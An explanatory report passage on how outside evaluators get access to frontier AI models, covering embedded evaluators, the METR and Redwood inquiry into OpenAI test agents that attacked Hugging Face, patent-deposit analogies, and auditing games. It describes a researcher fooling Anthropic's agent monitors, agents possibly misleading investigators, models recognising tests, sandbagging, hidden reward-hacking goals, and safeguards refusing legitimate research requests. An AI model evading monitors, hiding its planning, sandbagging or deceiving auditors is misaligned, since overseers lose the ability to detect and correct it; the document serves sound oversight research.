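*Model access for third-parties* reported in mid-2026 that almost no outside groups working on AI safety had access to the strongest internal models. A public release does not always solve the problem. One researcher commented that the safeguards on public Claude models had become a serious obstacle to safety research because the models refused legitimate requests. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for its pre-release tests, under a special arrangement.

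### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator embedded in a developer's offices and systems can test things that no interface to the model would reach. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks on Anthropic's internal systems, acting as a misbehaving model and trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher found several new weaknesses.

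A researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But METR pointed out that the researcher had been able to plan in private. If the monitors had been able to read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they do most of their difficult planning in writing that monitors can read. Anthropic could have described its monitors in a system card, but readers would not have learned from that how easily a skilled person could get past them.

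Giving outsiders access carries risks for the company, but Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use. The company can escort visitors, give them accounts that expire on a set date, and limit their access to what they need. It can also log every file they open and have them read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. These precautions take staff time, which may be short just before a release.

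Evaluators need precautions too, especially if they work with several competitors. According to *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know the details of an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the agreement in unusual detail, so readers can see how they affected the findings.

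The team consisted of two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, so they had six days there in total. They had seven questions to answer:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
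4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of OpenAI's test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The agreement excluded other important questions, such as whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

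By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and a large archive of the agents' messages to one another. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the company to find the records they asked for.

The first records the team received were far from complete. On the first visit, they got about 80 transcripts and then another 200, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, they took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the team could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the team had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

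OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search that the team could understand and check. This time the team sampled 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. By then they had drafted two reports, and they rewrote much of the second. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, its conclusions would have rested on a minority of the evidence.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. That model had taken part in the incident, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them. They also caught it making mistakes and expected that they had missed others.

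OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. People disagree about whether a company should have this power.

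The most serious limit was that the team could not use the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this internal research model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. The team could read what the model had done but could not find out what it would have done under other conditions.

That left the seventh question only partly answered. Some tasks in OpenAI's test were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and METR thought this had contributed to the agents' behaviour. With access to the model, the team could have run the test again without the impossible tasks and seen whether the behaviour went away.

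Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for tests of dangerous abilities rather than for investigations, but the comparison is still helpful. The team's transcripts were the sort of material an evaluator would get at AL3. However, the team had six days, less than a third of the time required even at AL1, and its access to the main model did not reach AL1.

In OpenAI's defence, it let the team in while its own investigation was still going on. The team arrived about two weeks after the period they were studying and published four weeks later, on the same day as OpenAI's own account. A court or public inquiry would probably have needed months just to obtain the documents. The inquiry was also voluntary, and METR took no fee from OpenAI. METR is funded by donations, although it accepts free access and computing credit from AI companies. When the team complained that their records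 were incomplete, OpenAI gave them more.

All of this is a good reason to accept a fast first report with gaps, but a weaker reason to leave the gaps open now that the need for speed has passed. OpenAI described the main model as encrypted, not deleted, so investigators could still run the missing experiments if OpenAI has kept the model and is willing to unlock it.

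## Where the comparison with biological deposits holds and fails

METR and Redwood could not rerun OpenAI's test because only OpenAI could unlock the model. A copy held by a custodian would have removed their dependence on OpenAI. People who propose such deposits often cite as a precedent the microbes that patent applicants have deposited for decades. That precedent is useful but misleading in some respects.

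| Point of comparison | Microbe | Model weights | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a recipe is not enough | Readers may never find the same strain | Readers can train a similar model but not the same one | Mostly |
| Use without understanding | Possible | Possible | Yes |
| Legal limits on who gets a sample | Well established | Would need new rules | In principle |
| Storage | A living sample that can die or mutate | A file that copies perfectly | No |
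| Changes over time | Usually one strain | Frequent revisions inside a changing system | Poorly |
| What a recipient gains | The organism, but not the right to sell it | Most of a working product | Partly |
| Reason for depositing | To get a patent | To let others investigate | No |

### What the two deposits have in common

Patent offices want a deposit when a reader could follow the written description and still not get the same biological material. WIPO's *Further Study on the Sufficiency of Disclosure (Part I)* (2022) gives an example from the Japanese patent office's handbook. An inventor finds a new bacterial strain in mud from Toyama Bay and shows that it breaks down dioxin, a toxic pollutant. The inventor can say where the mud came from, but another scoop from the same place may not contain the strain, so the office requires a deposit. The British office takes the same view of any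 new organism that depends on a random event unlikely to happen again.

Training also depends partly on chance. WilmerHale's *Amgen Hasn't Resolved Questions On AI Medical Invention Patents* (2024) adds that developers often build models by trial and error, and that a model rebuilt without the same sequence of failures may behave very differently. But a second training run usually produces a broadly similar model, while a second mud sample may contain nothing useful. Depositing a model's weights would therefore help people study that model's quirks more than it would help them build models of the same type.

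People can use a deposited model or a deposited culture without understanding it. The depositor of a culture doesn't even need to know its species. According to WIPO's *General Requirements for Deposit and Furnishing of Samples*, a laboratory code number is enough to identify a culture, and a scientific description is only "strongly recommended".

A patent application must still describe the deposited material, and the deposit must match that description. In the EPO's decision T 418/89, which WIPO summarises, the applicant had deposited cells whose antibodies differed from the ones in the claims. The depositary's recommended techniques also failed to produce the antibodies. The board found the disclosure insufficient. A deposited model would have the same defects if it fell short of the scores in its system card, or ran only with help from the developer's engineers.

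### How depositaries handle dangerous organisms

In the US, safety or public-health law can limit access to a deposit, but only through restrictions that serve "the public, as opposed to the private, welfare", as the USPTO explains. Owners must permanently lift their own restrictions when the patent issues, although they may still require requests in a set format. A developer therefore could not withhold deposited weights just because rivals might copy them or because it considered the model dangerous. To restrict access, it would need to point to a law or regulation.

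Similarly, in Article 5 of the Budapest Treaty, which Likumi.lv reproduces, member states recognise that they should restrict the export or import of deposits only for national security or because of dangers to health or the environment.

Each depositary also limits what it will store. WIPO's *American Type Culture Collection (ATCC)* (2019) gives that collection's maximum as biosafety level 3, one below the level for agents such as the Ebola virus, which is the highest of four. The main German collection accepts only organisms in the two lowest of four risk groups and can refuse anything it considers an unacceptable hazard, according to WIPO's *Leibniz-Institut DSMZ-Deutsche Sammlung von Mikroorganismen und Zellkulturen GmbH (DSMZ)* (2023). In Britain, Public Health England's *Patent deposits* lists viruses up to Hazard Group 3, also the second-highest of four. The agency's *How to submit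 patent deposits* requires a risk assessment for every deposit, and approval from the national safety regulator for higher-risk genetically modified organisms.

A laboratory that wants a dangerous sample from the American collection must pass two separate checks. First, the patent office must certify that the laboratory is entitled to the sample under patent law. Even then, the collection withholds the sample until it confirms that the laboratory can comply with health and safety rules. If the organism is potentially very dangerous, the laboratory must also sign a statement accepting responsibility, and some organisms require a government permit.

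This would be a good model for weights, because the body that decides who has a legitimate reason to examine them may know little about whether the recipient can keep them safe. But the collections can rely on public authorities that have sorted organisms into risk groups and regulate the laboratories that handle them. A custodian of weights would need similar categories and licences for AI. These three collections also offer no precedent for accepting the most dangerous material.

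### Europe's independent experts

The EPO publishes patent applications before it decides whether to grant them, and from then on anyone can request a sample of a deposited organism. The requester normally has to promise to use the sample only for experiments and not to pass it on. Some applicants want more protection than this promise, because the requester may be a competitor.

The European Patent Office's *Rule 32 Expert solution* lets applicants insist that samples of the deposited material go only to an independent expert. Applicants must choose this option before the office finishes preparing the application for publication. The restriction lasts until the patent is granted, or for 20 years from the filing date if the application fails.

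The person who wants the information nominates the expert. A decision by the president of the European Patent Office (2017) requires the expert to have experience in biotechnology and access to suitable facilities, to do the work personally as far as possible, and to keep the sample from third parties. Assistants can help under the expert's supervision. The person who nominated the expert gets the expert's opinion but not the organism.

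Requesters used to have to pick an expert from an official list or get the applicant's approval. The European Patent Office (2017) announced that it was ending both conditions to give requesters more choice. Experts now sign a declaration that they know of no reason to doubt their independence. The office does not have to check the declaration, and it contacts the requester only if it has serious doubts.

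A similar rule for AI would let a hospital, for example, nominate an expert to test a deposited diagnostic model without the developer's consent. The hospital would learn how the model performed on patients like its own but would never hold the weights. This would be an advantage over most current reviews of frontier models, in which the developer agrees to the reviewer in advance.

The European rule has too few safeguards to copy unchanged, though. An expert who leaks a microbe usually harms mainly the applicant, but a leaked frontier model could harm many other people. An expert given access to a model should have to pass an outside check and work on the custodian's computers. Rule 32 also protects an applicant only until its patent issues, but a leak would be just as dangerous after that.

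### A living culture and a computer file

Keeping a microbe available takes continual work. The American collection asks for 25 frozen or freeze-dried vials of most microbes, and the depositor usually has to send more if the vials run out. If the culture dies, the depositor can keep the original deposit date by replacing it within three months. If it survives but loses the properties that made it useful, the depositor has to make a supplemental deposit, which gets a new date and number.

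Model weights avoid most of the problems of preserving biological deposits. A custodian can make any number of perfect copies and use a cryptographic commitment to check that none of them has changed. When a depositor replaces a culture, the custodian has only the depositor's word that the new one matches the original.

A deposited microbe is much easier to use than a deposited model. The German collection charges €140 plus freight for a sample, and a laboratory with ordinary equipment can usually grow as much of the organism as it needs. Anyone can copy the weights of a model like Kimi K3 almost for free, but few can afford the chips to run them.

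In this respect a model is more like a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that does nothing until it is inside a cell. The German collection asks depositors to send a suitable host cell with a plasmid if its public collection doesn't have one. Under the EPO's guidelines, an applicant must also deposit any host that the public cannot get and the application cannot adequately describe. The same principle would cover any private software a model needs, but not the chips it runs on.

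Deposits work less well for something that keeps changing. Microbes mutate, and the British patent office allows an applicant to claim mutants of a deposited strain if they still make the desired product, such as an antibiotic. That works for patents because the product is what matters. But a safety reviewer needs the revised version of a model as well as the original, because the new version may write equally good code but be more willing to help with a cyberattack.

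Combinations are also a problem. The German collection refuses mixtures of more than two microbes, but a commercial AI system may combine a model with several filters, a set of standing instructions and a dozen tools, all of which can change while the model's weights stay the same.

### What gene sequencing changed

Weights are already a sequence of numbers, so the history of biological deposits after DNA became easy to read is relevant. For short pieces of DNA, the legal need for a deposit has largely gone. Denberg and Winner cited a 1989 paper from the New Zealand patent office, which said that applicants could normally define a plasmid in writing by giving its full sequence. By 2022, several countries had told WIPO that some materials, such as plasmids, need no deposit if the applicant supplies the complete sequence or a reproducible method of making them.

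Some countries still require deposits of living cells. Brazil requires one when an inventor has selected a microbe from random mutants, and Britain requires one when an invention depends on a particular cell line. This is probably because a laboratory can order a plasmid made from its sequence but cannot easily build a living cell from a genome. The genome of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, has about 4.6 million letters and fits into little more than a megabyte, but most laboratories that wanted the bacterium would still ask for a sample.

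Sequencing has therefore replaced deposits where people can make the biological material from its sequence. Weights easily meet that condition, because a computer can run them directly from the file. An applicant could in theory submit the weights with the patent application, much as applicants now submit DNA sequences in a standard computer format. No deposit would then be necessary, by the same reasoning that applies to plasmids.

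Patents are public, so including a model's complete weights in one would publish the model. Inventors deposit microbes because a written description may not let readers make them, whereas developers would deposit weights with a custodian to keep them private, since readers could use them to run the model. This is a sound reason for using a custodian, but it is closer to the reason for escrow than to the reason for biological deposits.

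Submitting the weights would not remove the need for an explanation. The EPO does not accept a program listing as the sole disclosure of an invention. It asks for a description, mostly in normal language, that someone with general programming skills can understand. A list of weights would presumably not meet that standard.

### What a recipient could do with the deposit

Anyone who gets a sample of a patented microbe has the working invention, but a rival that wanted to sell an antibiotic made by the microbe would still need a factory, clinical trials and regulatory approval. It would also need the patent owner's permission. USDA's *Accessing Patented Seed or Plant Material from an International Depositary Authority* notes that receiving a deposited sample does not give the recipient a right to use it while a patent covers it.

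IPWatchdog's *Biological Deposits in Patent Applications* warns that if an inventor deposits several cell lines but the patent covers only some of them, competitors can use the others commercially. It advises inventors to consider keeping an invention secret if the risk from public samples outweighs the value of a patent.

Weights would give a rival much more. A company that already had the chips and software could start selling access to the model within days. It would lack the original developer's customers and reputation, but it would have avoided the cost of training.

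Copyright might not stop a rival from using the developer's weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal paper, argues that copyright probably does not protect weights in most cases, because an automated process, not a human author, determines the individual numbers. A patent on the model might stop the rival, but only if the developer had applied for one and its claims covered what the rival was doing.

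### One deposited model and a claim to many

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) shows that a deposit might do little for a developer seeking broad patent protection. Amgen had patented antibodies that lower cholesterol by binding to the protein PCSK9 and blocking its activity. It claimed every antibody that did this, and sued Sanofi over a competing product.

Amgen had given the amino acid sequences of 26 antibodies, but its claims covered "millions", according to Ballard Spahr's *Supreme Court Affirms Lack of Enablement for Amgens Patent Claims* (2023). The patent described two ways to find the rest. Readers could make new antibodies and test whether each one worked, or change parts of a known antibody and test the results. Justia's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023) reports that three courts in turn sided with Sanofi, which had called Amgen's methods trial and error.

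The Supreme Court ruled that "the more one claims, the more one must enable" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2023). An applicant can still leave readers to do a reasonable amount of experimentation, and need not describe every member of a class if it identifies a general quality that makes them all work. In *Supreme Court rules invalid Amgen's patent on cholesterol-lowering drug*, Fraser (2023) notes that the court did not set a higher standard for broad claims, but expects most of them to be much harder to support in practice.

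Suppose a developer deposits a model that finds 80% of the security flaws in a standard set of programs, and claims every neural network that finds at least as many. The deposit would let readers use one such network, but they would have to do their own research to get others with different designs and training data. Amgen's 26 antibodies could not support its claim, so a single model would be unlikely to support the developer's. The developer might have a stronger case if it had found a training technique that reliably gave networks this ability. But it could describe that technique in writing, so the deposit would add little.

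Similarly, the British patent office considers it virtually impossible to support a claim to a whole new species of microbe with a deposit alone.

A narrower claim would be easier to get, but most developers would be giving up a valuable secret for protection that might not be worth much. Denberg and Winner warned that a court might read a patent that relied on a deposit as covering only the deposited material, although no US court had ruled on this by 1991. If so, a rival could avoid the patent by training its own model in much the same way. WilmerHale adds that a narrow claim granted today may not cover the models in use six months later.

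None of this counts against depositing a model for safety purposes. Investigators who want to know why a particular model attacked a hospital's computers need that model, whether or not it represents a broad class.

### Deposits for patents and deposits for safety

Disclosure is a condition of getting a patent, so an inventor who doesn't want one doesn't have to deposit anything, and an applicant who fails to make a necessary deposit risks losing only the patent. A frontier developer that relies on trade secrecy would therefore be unaffected even if every patent office accepted model weights as deposits.

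Developers that did want patents might not have to make deposits either. In decision T 412/93, an EPO board held that if the route to an invention is certain but "long and laborious", the applicant does not have to supply samples to help readers. An applicant could argue that a good enough training recipe makes the route to a frontier model certain, even though training takes a huge amount of computing power. Germany told WIPO that opaque models do not usually cause a disclosure problem if the applicant explains which algorithm to use and how to train it. Turkey, however, thought that applications for pure black boxes would probably fail.

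WIPO also notes that patent offices usually lack the facilities for a forensic examination of a biological deposit. A safety regime would depend on such examinations, since the main purpose would be to find out what the developer had not disclosed about the model.

Governments that want safety deposits would therefore have to create a separate legal duty, with penalties that matter to a company with no patent to lose. They would also need a different deadline, because patent applicants generally deposit a microbe by the date they file, but a model can cause harm before its developer files anything or releases it publicly. A safety law could require a deposit when a company first uses a sufficiently capable model internally, and another after each major revision.

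Some of the Budapest system's rules would still be worth copying. A depositor promises not to withdraw a microbe and remains bound by that promise even if it abandons its patent application. The depositor also cannot stop the custodian from giving samples to people legally entitled to them. If the same rules applied to model weights, a developer could not withdraw a model after an embarrassing incident or block an investigator legally entitled to examine it.

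## How much access a reviewer needs

A law that entitled investigators to examine a deposited model would have to specify what they could do with it. Deeper access would let them test more, but it would also reveal more about how the developer built the model. Researchers have argued about the right level of access for years, and several groups have now run experiments on it.

### The case against relying on outputs

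*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deep access. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models had seen little more than outputs and summary documents. Auditors with only this access can try a tiny share of the possible prompts, so they mostly find the problems they thought to look for. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who gets a refusal also can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

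Auditors who have the weights can search for bad behaviour more efficiently. A computer can estimate how changing each word of a prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer, then improve the prompt step by step. Without the weights, auditors rely on slower trial and error. Several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 started on open models, where the attackers could make these estimates. Auditors who can fine-tune a model can also check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

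Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can just collect examples in which the answer stays the same, but one who also sees activations can train a classifier on them to tell whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, and so can't be tailoring its answers to them. That would be stronger evidence than a set of unchanged answers, but a capable model will nearly always represent something the user has just told it, so the test would rarely clear a capable model.

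Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see code, training data, documents and the results of the developer's own tests. They say a rigorous audit needs all this access, but that access alone is not enough.

### Why outputs might be enough

Developers have resisted giving so much access, largely to protect trade secrets. While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

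In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) give better reasons to value output testing. Auditors can easily query a system many times, the same method works whatever is inside the system, and the results reflect how it behaves in practice. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leave open when auditors need more.

Testing relies on the weak assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model able to recognise tests could look harmless in them and act differently afterwards. It concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does such evaluations itself. But its worry is reasonable, since Anthropic has found signs that Claude recognises some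 tests.

### Hiding a fault and seeing who finds it

The most direct way to measure how much access helps a reviewer is to plant a fault in a model and ask people to find it. Anthropic's researchers call this an auditing game, and they published the results of one in 2025. They trained a model to have a goal and conceal it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams of human auditors who did not know the goal then investigated the model.

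*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that the team that failed could use the model only through an ordinary programming interface.

That result supports the argument for deep access, but only weakly. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the game which of them mattered. A planted goal may leave obvious traces in the training data, which a team could find by searching the text without looking at the weights.

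Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents, which can play it many times without remembering the answer. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the goal. But Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so these figures may overstate the agents' ability.

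Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more models, and their results were less favourable to white-box access. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour by two methods and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

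With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write a wide variety of openings, which the model being audited continued as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations averaged 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, compared with 40.2% for chat, but did slightly worse than chat on the models most strongly trained not to confess. One tool meant to make models more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because models confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

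Reviewers may still need access to internals, for a few reasons. The best tool needs more than a chat window, so a reviewer of a closed model might have to ask the developer to enable it. None of the tools searched the training data, which had been very useful in the earlier game. And the investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, often misread good evidence. For example, one target model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. An interpretability tool pointed to features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

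Human auditors also struggled in a game about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a trigger such as a password. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

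The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. The activations pointed to a sandbagging model, but the honest models' odd habits caused false alarms. The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored a sandbagging model's full performance. But the same kind of training sometimes improved honest models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

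This result is more useful to safety reviewers than the score suggests, because a reviewer who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack doesn't have to prove that the model was hiding the ability, as long as fine-tuning brings it out. Fine-tuning requires only AL2, the middle of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that it may work less well on models that sandbag without having been deliberately made to.

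### Trading access for queries and computing power

If a developer refuses to reveal activations, a reviewer could ask for more queries or more computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues measured when this would be a good trade. They simulated auditors with small neural networks, called probes, trained on examples with known answers. They varied how much of the model each probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, which represented the auditor's computing power. The lowest level of access was the model's plain answer. Higher levels added the scores behind the answer, then activations from successive layers (stages of the model's calculation), starting nearest the output.

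For two of their three tasks, they report a measure called AUROC. For a lie detector that rates how suspicious each reply looks, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If a detector rates three lies at 9, 7 and 4, and two honest replies at 5 and 2, the lie has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

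A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. One that scores about 0.96 might catch 90% of lies while flagging 10% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, the detector would catch 90 of the 100 lies in 100,000 replies, but it would also flag 9,990 honest ones.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of seeing more internals | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
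|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large | Cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Spot a substituted answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
| Spot a lie | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | First visible layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average | Raised AUROC by 0.17 without layers and 0.06 with them | Raised AUROC by at most 0.035 with the most data |

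A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of men's loan applications and 45% of women's, the gap is 0.15. An auditor can calculate this from the model's answers, and mainly needs enough of them. A simple comparison of 50 men and 50 women would typically be off by about 0.1, while one with 5,000 of each would be off by about 0.01.

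In the second task, the developer cheats. For example, an auditor asks about one loan applicant, and the developer returns the model's answer for a similar applicant who got the opposite decision. Probes given only the yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, however many queries they had, because either answer was plausible. Access to activations helped, even those from the layer nearest the input, which probably retain details of the applicant the model actually processed. But even probes with access to every layer were often wrong.

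For short answers, a cryptographic proof like FlashProve's would catch this kind of cheating more reliably than a probe and expose less of the model.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used replies from language models instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Probes with 100 transcripts and activations from one layer scored 0.92 on average, slightly better than the 0.90 for probes with 3,000 transcripts and no activations. Probes with both 3,000 transcripts and the layer's activations scored 0.98. Each further layer added at most 0.01, so a developer could give a reviewer most of the benefit while revealing much less than the whole model.

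The benefit of more access also varied between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule based on tests of one model might require too much or too little access to another.

More importantly, these scores are for the kind of lie used to train the probes. With the most data and full access, probes averaged 0.99 on that kind but only 0.67 on new kinds, such as a model pretending not to know an answer when the user has harmful intentions. On another kind, in which a model picks a different answer under similar pressure, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, and more access sometimes did too.

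The probes may have learned partly to recognise the effects of being told to lie, rather than lying itself. A reviewer of a new frontier model can't collect labelled examples of a form of deception nobody has seen, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well such a detector would work.

None of the models in this study was a frontier system. The small classifiers took only five numbers as input, and the largest language model had 72 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The simulated auditors could only observe the models. They could not fine-tune them, change their activations, search their training data or choose questions based on earlier answers. Other methods might learn more from the same access.

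The exact figures are therefore a poor basis for regulation, but Goyal and colleagues' main recommendation is sensible. Rules should set access, queries and computing power together for each type of audit. More queries would be a fair substitute for access to activations when auditing lending decisions, but not when checking whether the developer is returning genuine answers.

### Which version the reviewer gets

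A reviewer also needs to know which version of the model they are testing. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is an example of how this can go wrong.

In the original system card, Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, such as work on training systems or chip design. When Fable 5's safeguards caught a risky request about biology or cybersecurity, the user saw a notice and got a reply from a less powerful model. The limits on help with AI development would be invisible to users. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, adding steering vectors to its activations or applying a light form of fine-tuning, according to the passage Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported.

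Many AI researchers were furious. Critics worried that the limits, especially the secrecy, would hinder academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Within two days of publishing the card, Anthropic changed course and said it would visibly send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company explained that visible safeguards take longer to get right because people can probe them for weaknesses, and that it had wanted to launch quickly. It called that choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, Willison reports.

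Anthropic recorded the change in the card's list of corrections. It also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards because the footnote was no longer relevant.

The 0.03% figure understates how much the limits could have affected a reviewer testing whether Fable 5 could automate AI research, because most of that reviewer's requests would have been the kinds Anthropic was targeting. Under the original plan, a reviewer using the public service could have tested a deliberately weakened model and underestimated what it could do. The system card warned that limits existed, but the reviewer could not have told from a poor answer whether the model was unable to do better or Anthropic was holding it back.

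A cryptographic commitment to the weights would not have solved this either, because changing a prompt or adding a steering vector does not alter the weights file.

Reviewers sometimes need a more restricted version of a model as well as the least restricted one. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. Fable, which is for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Suppose the less restricted version succeeds at 40 of 50 practice break-ins and the public version succeeds at two. The first result better indicates what someone who stole the weights could do, and the second what an ordinary customer could do. A reviewer needs both to judge how much depends on the safeguards.

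The stage at which reviewers get access also matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged this in September, but according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November fall short of it.

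### From access to evidence

By late September 2026, several leading companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, which raised the question of how to make the results useful. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, addresses that question. The experiments so far support the claim in its title. In the sandbagging game, the auditors had access to activations and still misclassified four of the five models.

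A company could use this point as an excuse to give reviewers less access. But a reviewer without enough access may get no evidence on some questions, as METR and Redwood found when they could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

To interpret a review that found nothing, readers need to know how often the reviewer's methods find a problem that is really there. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% suspicion that a model has a serious hidden behaviour, investigates, and finds nothing. If the method catches 35.5% of such behaviours, the success rate of ordinary chat in AuditBench, the suspicion should fall only to about 14%. With the 58.0% success rate of AuditBench's best tool, it should fall to about 10%. It would take a method that catches 95% of them to bring it down to about 1%. (These figures assume that the method never raises false alarms.)

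Reviewers could estimate this rate by having someone else plant faults in copies of the model under review, then reporting how many of those faults they found. The estimate would be rough, because planted faults may not be as hard to find as natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge naturally, while Taylor and colleagues think deliberately trained sandbagging may be harder to detect than the accidental kind. Even so, readers would learn more from a rough rate than from a statement that the reviewer had full access and found no problems.

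Using more than one team would also help. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask companies to embed several organisations with different expertise, and ask evaluators to be open about their methods and access. Different methods miss different things. In AuditBench, ordinary chat identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, while an agent with summaries from an automated testing tool identified it in 37. For a model that agreed with users even when they were wrong, chat succeeded in 17 runs and the agent with the summaries in 41.

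## What disclosure puts at risk

Letting several teams review a model gives more people access to the developer's secrets, and depositing the model creates another copy of its weights, the developer's most valuable file. Theft of the weights would be the worst outcome, but reviewers could also leak training methods. Testing can also put outsiders at risk. In 2026, some models attacked outsiders' computers while evaluators were testing them.

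### Why the weights are the most sensitive item

A thief who steals a model's weights has the model itself, rather than just the information about it in a developer's test reports. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, says that a stolen weight file gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability". The thief needs chips and software to run the model, but no further research.

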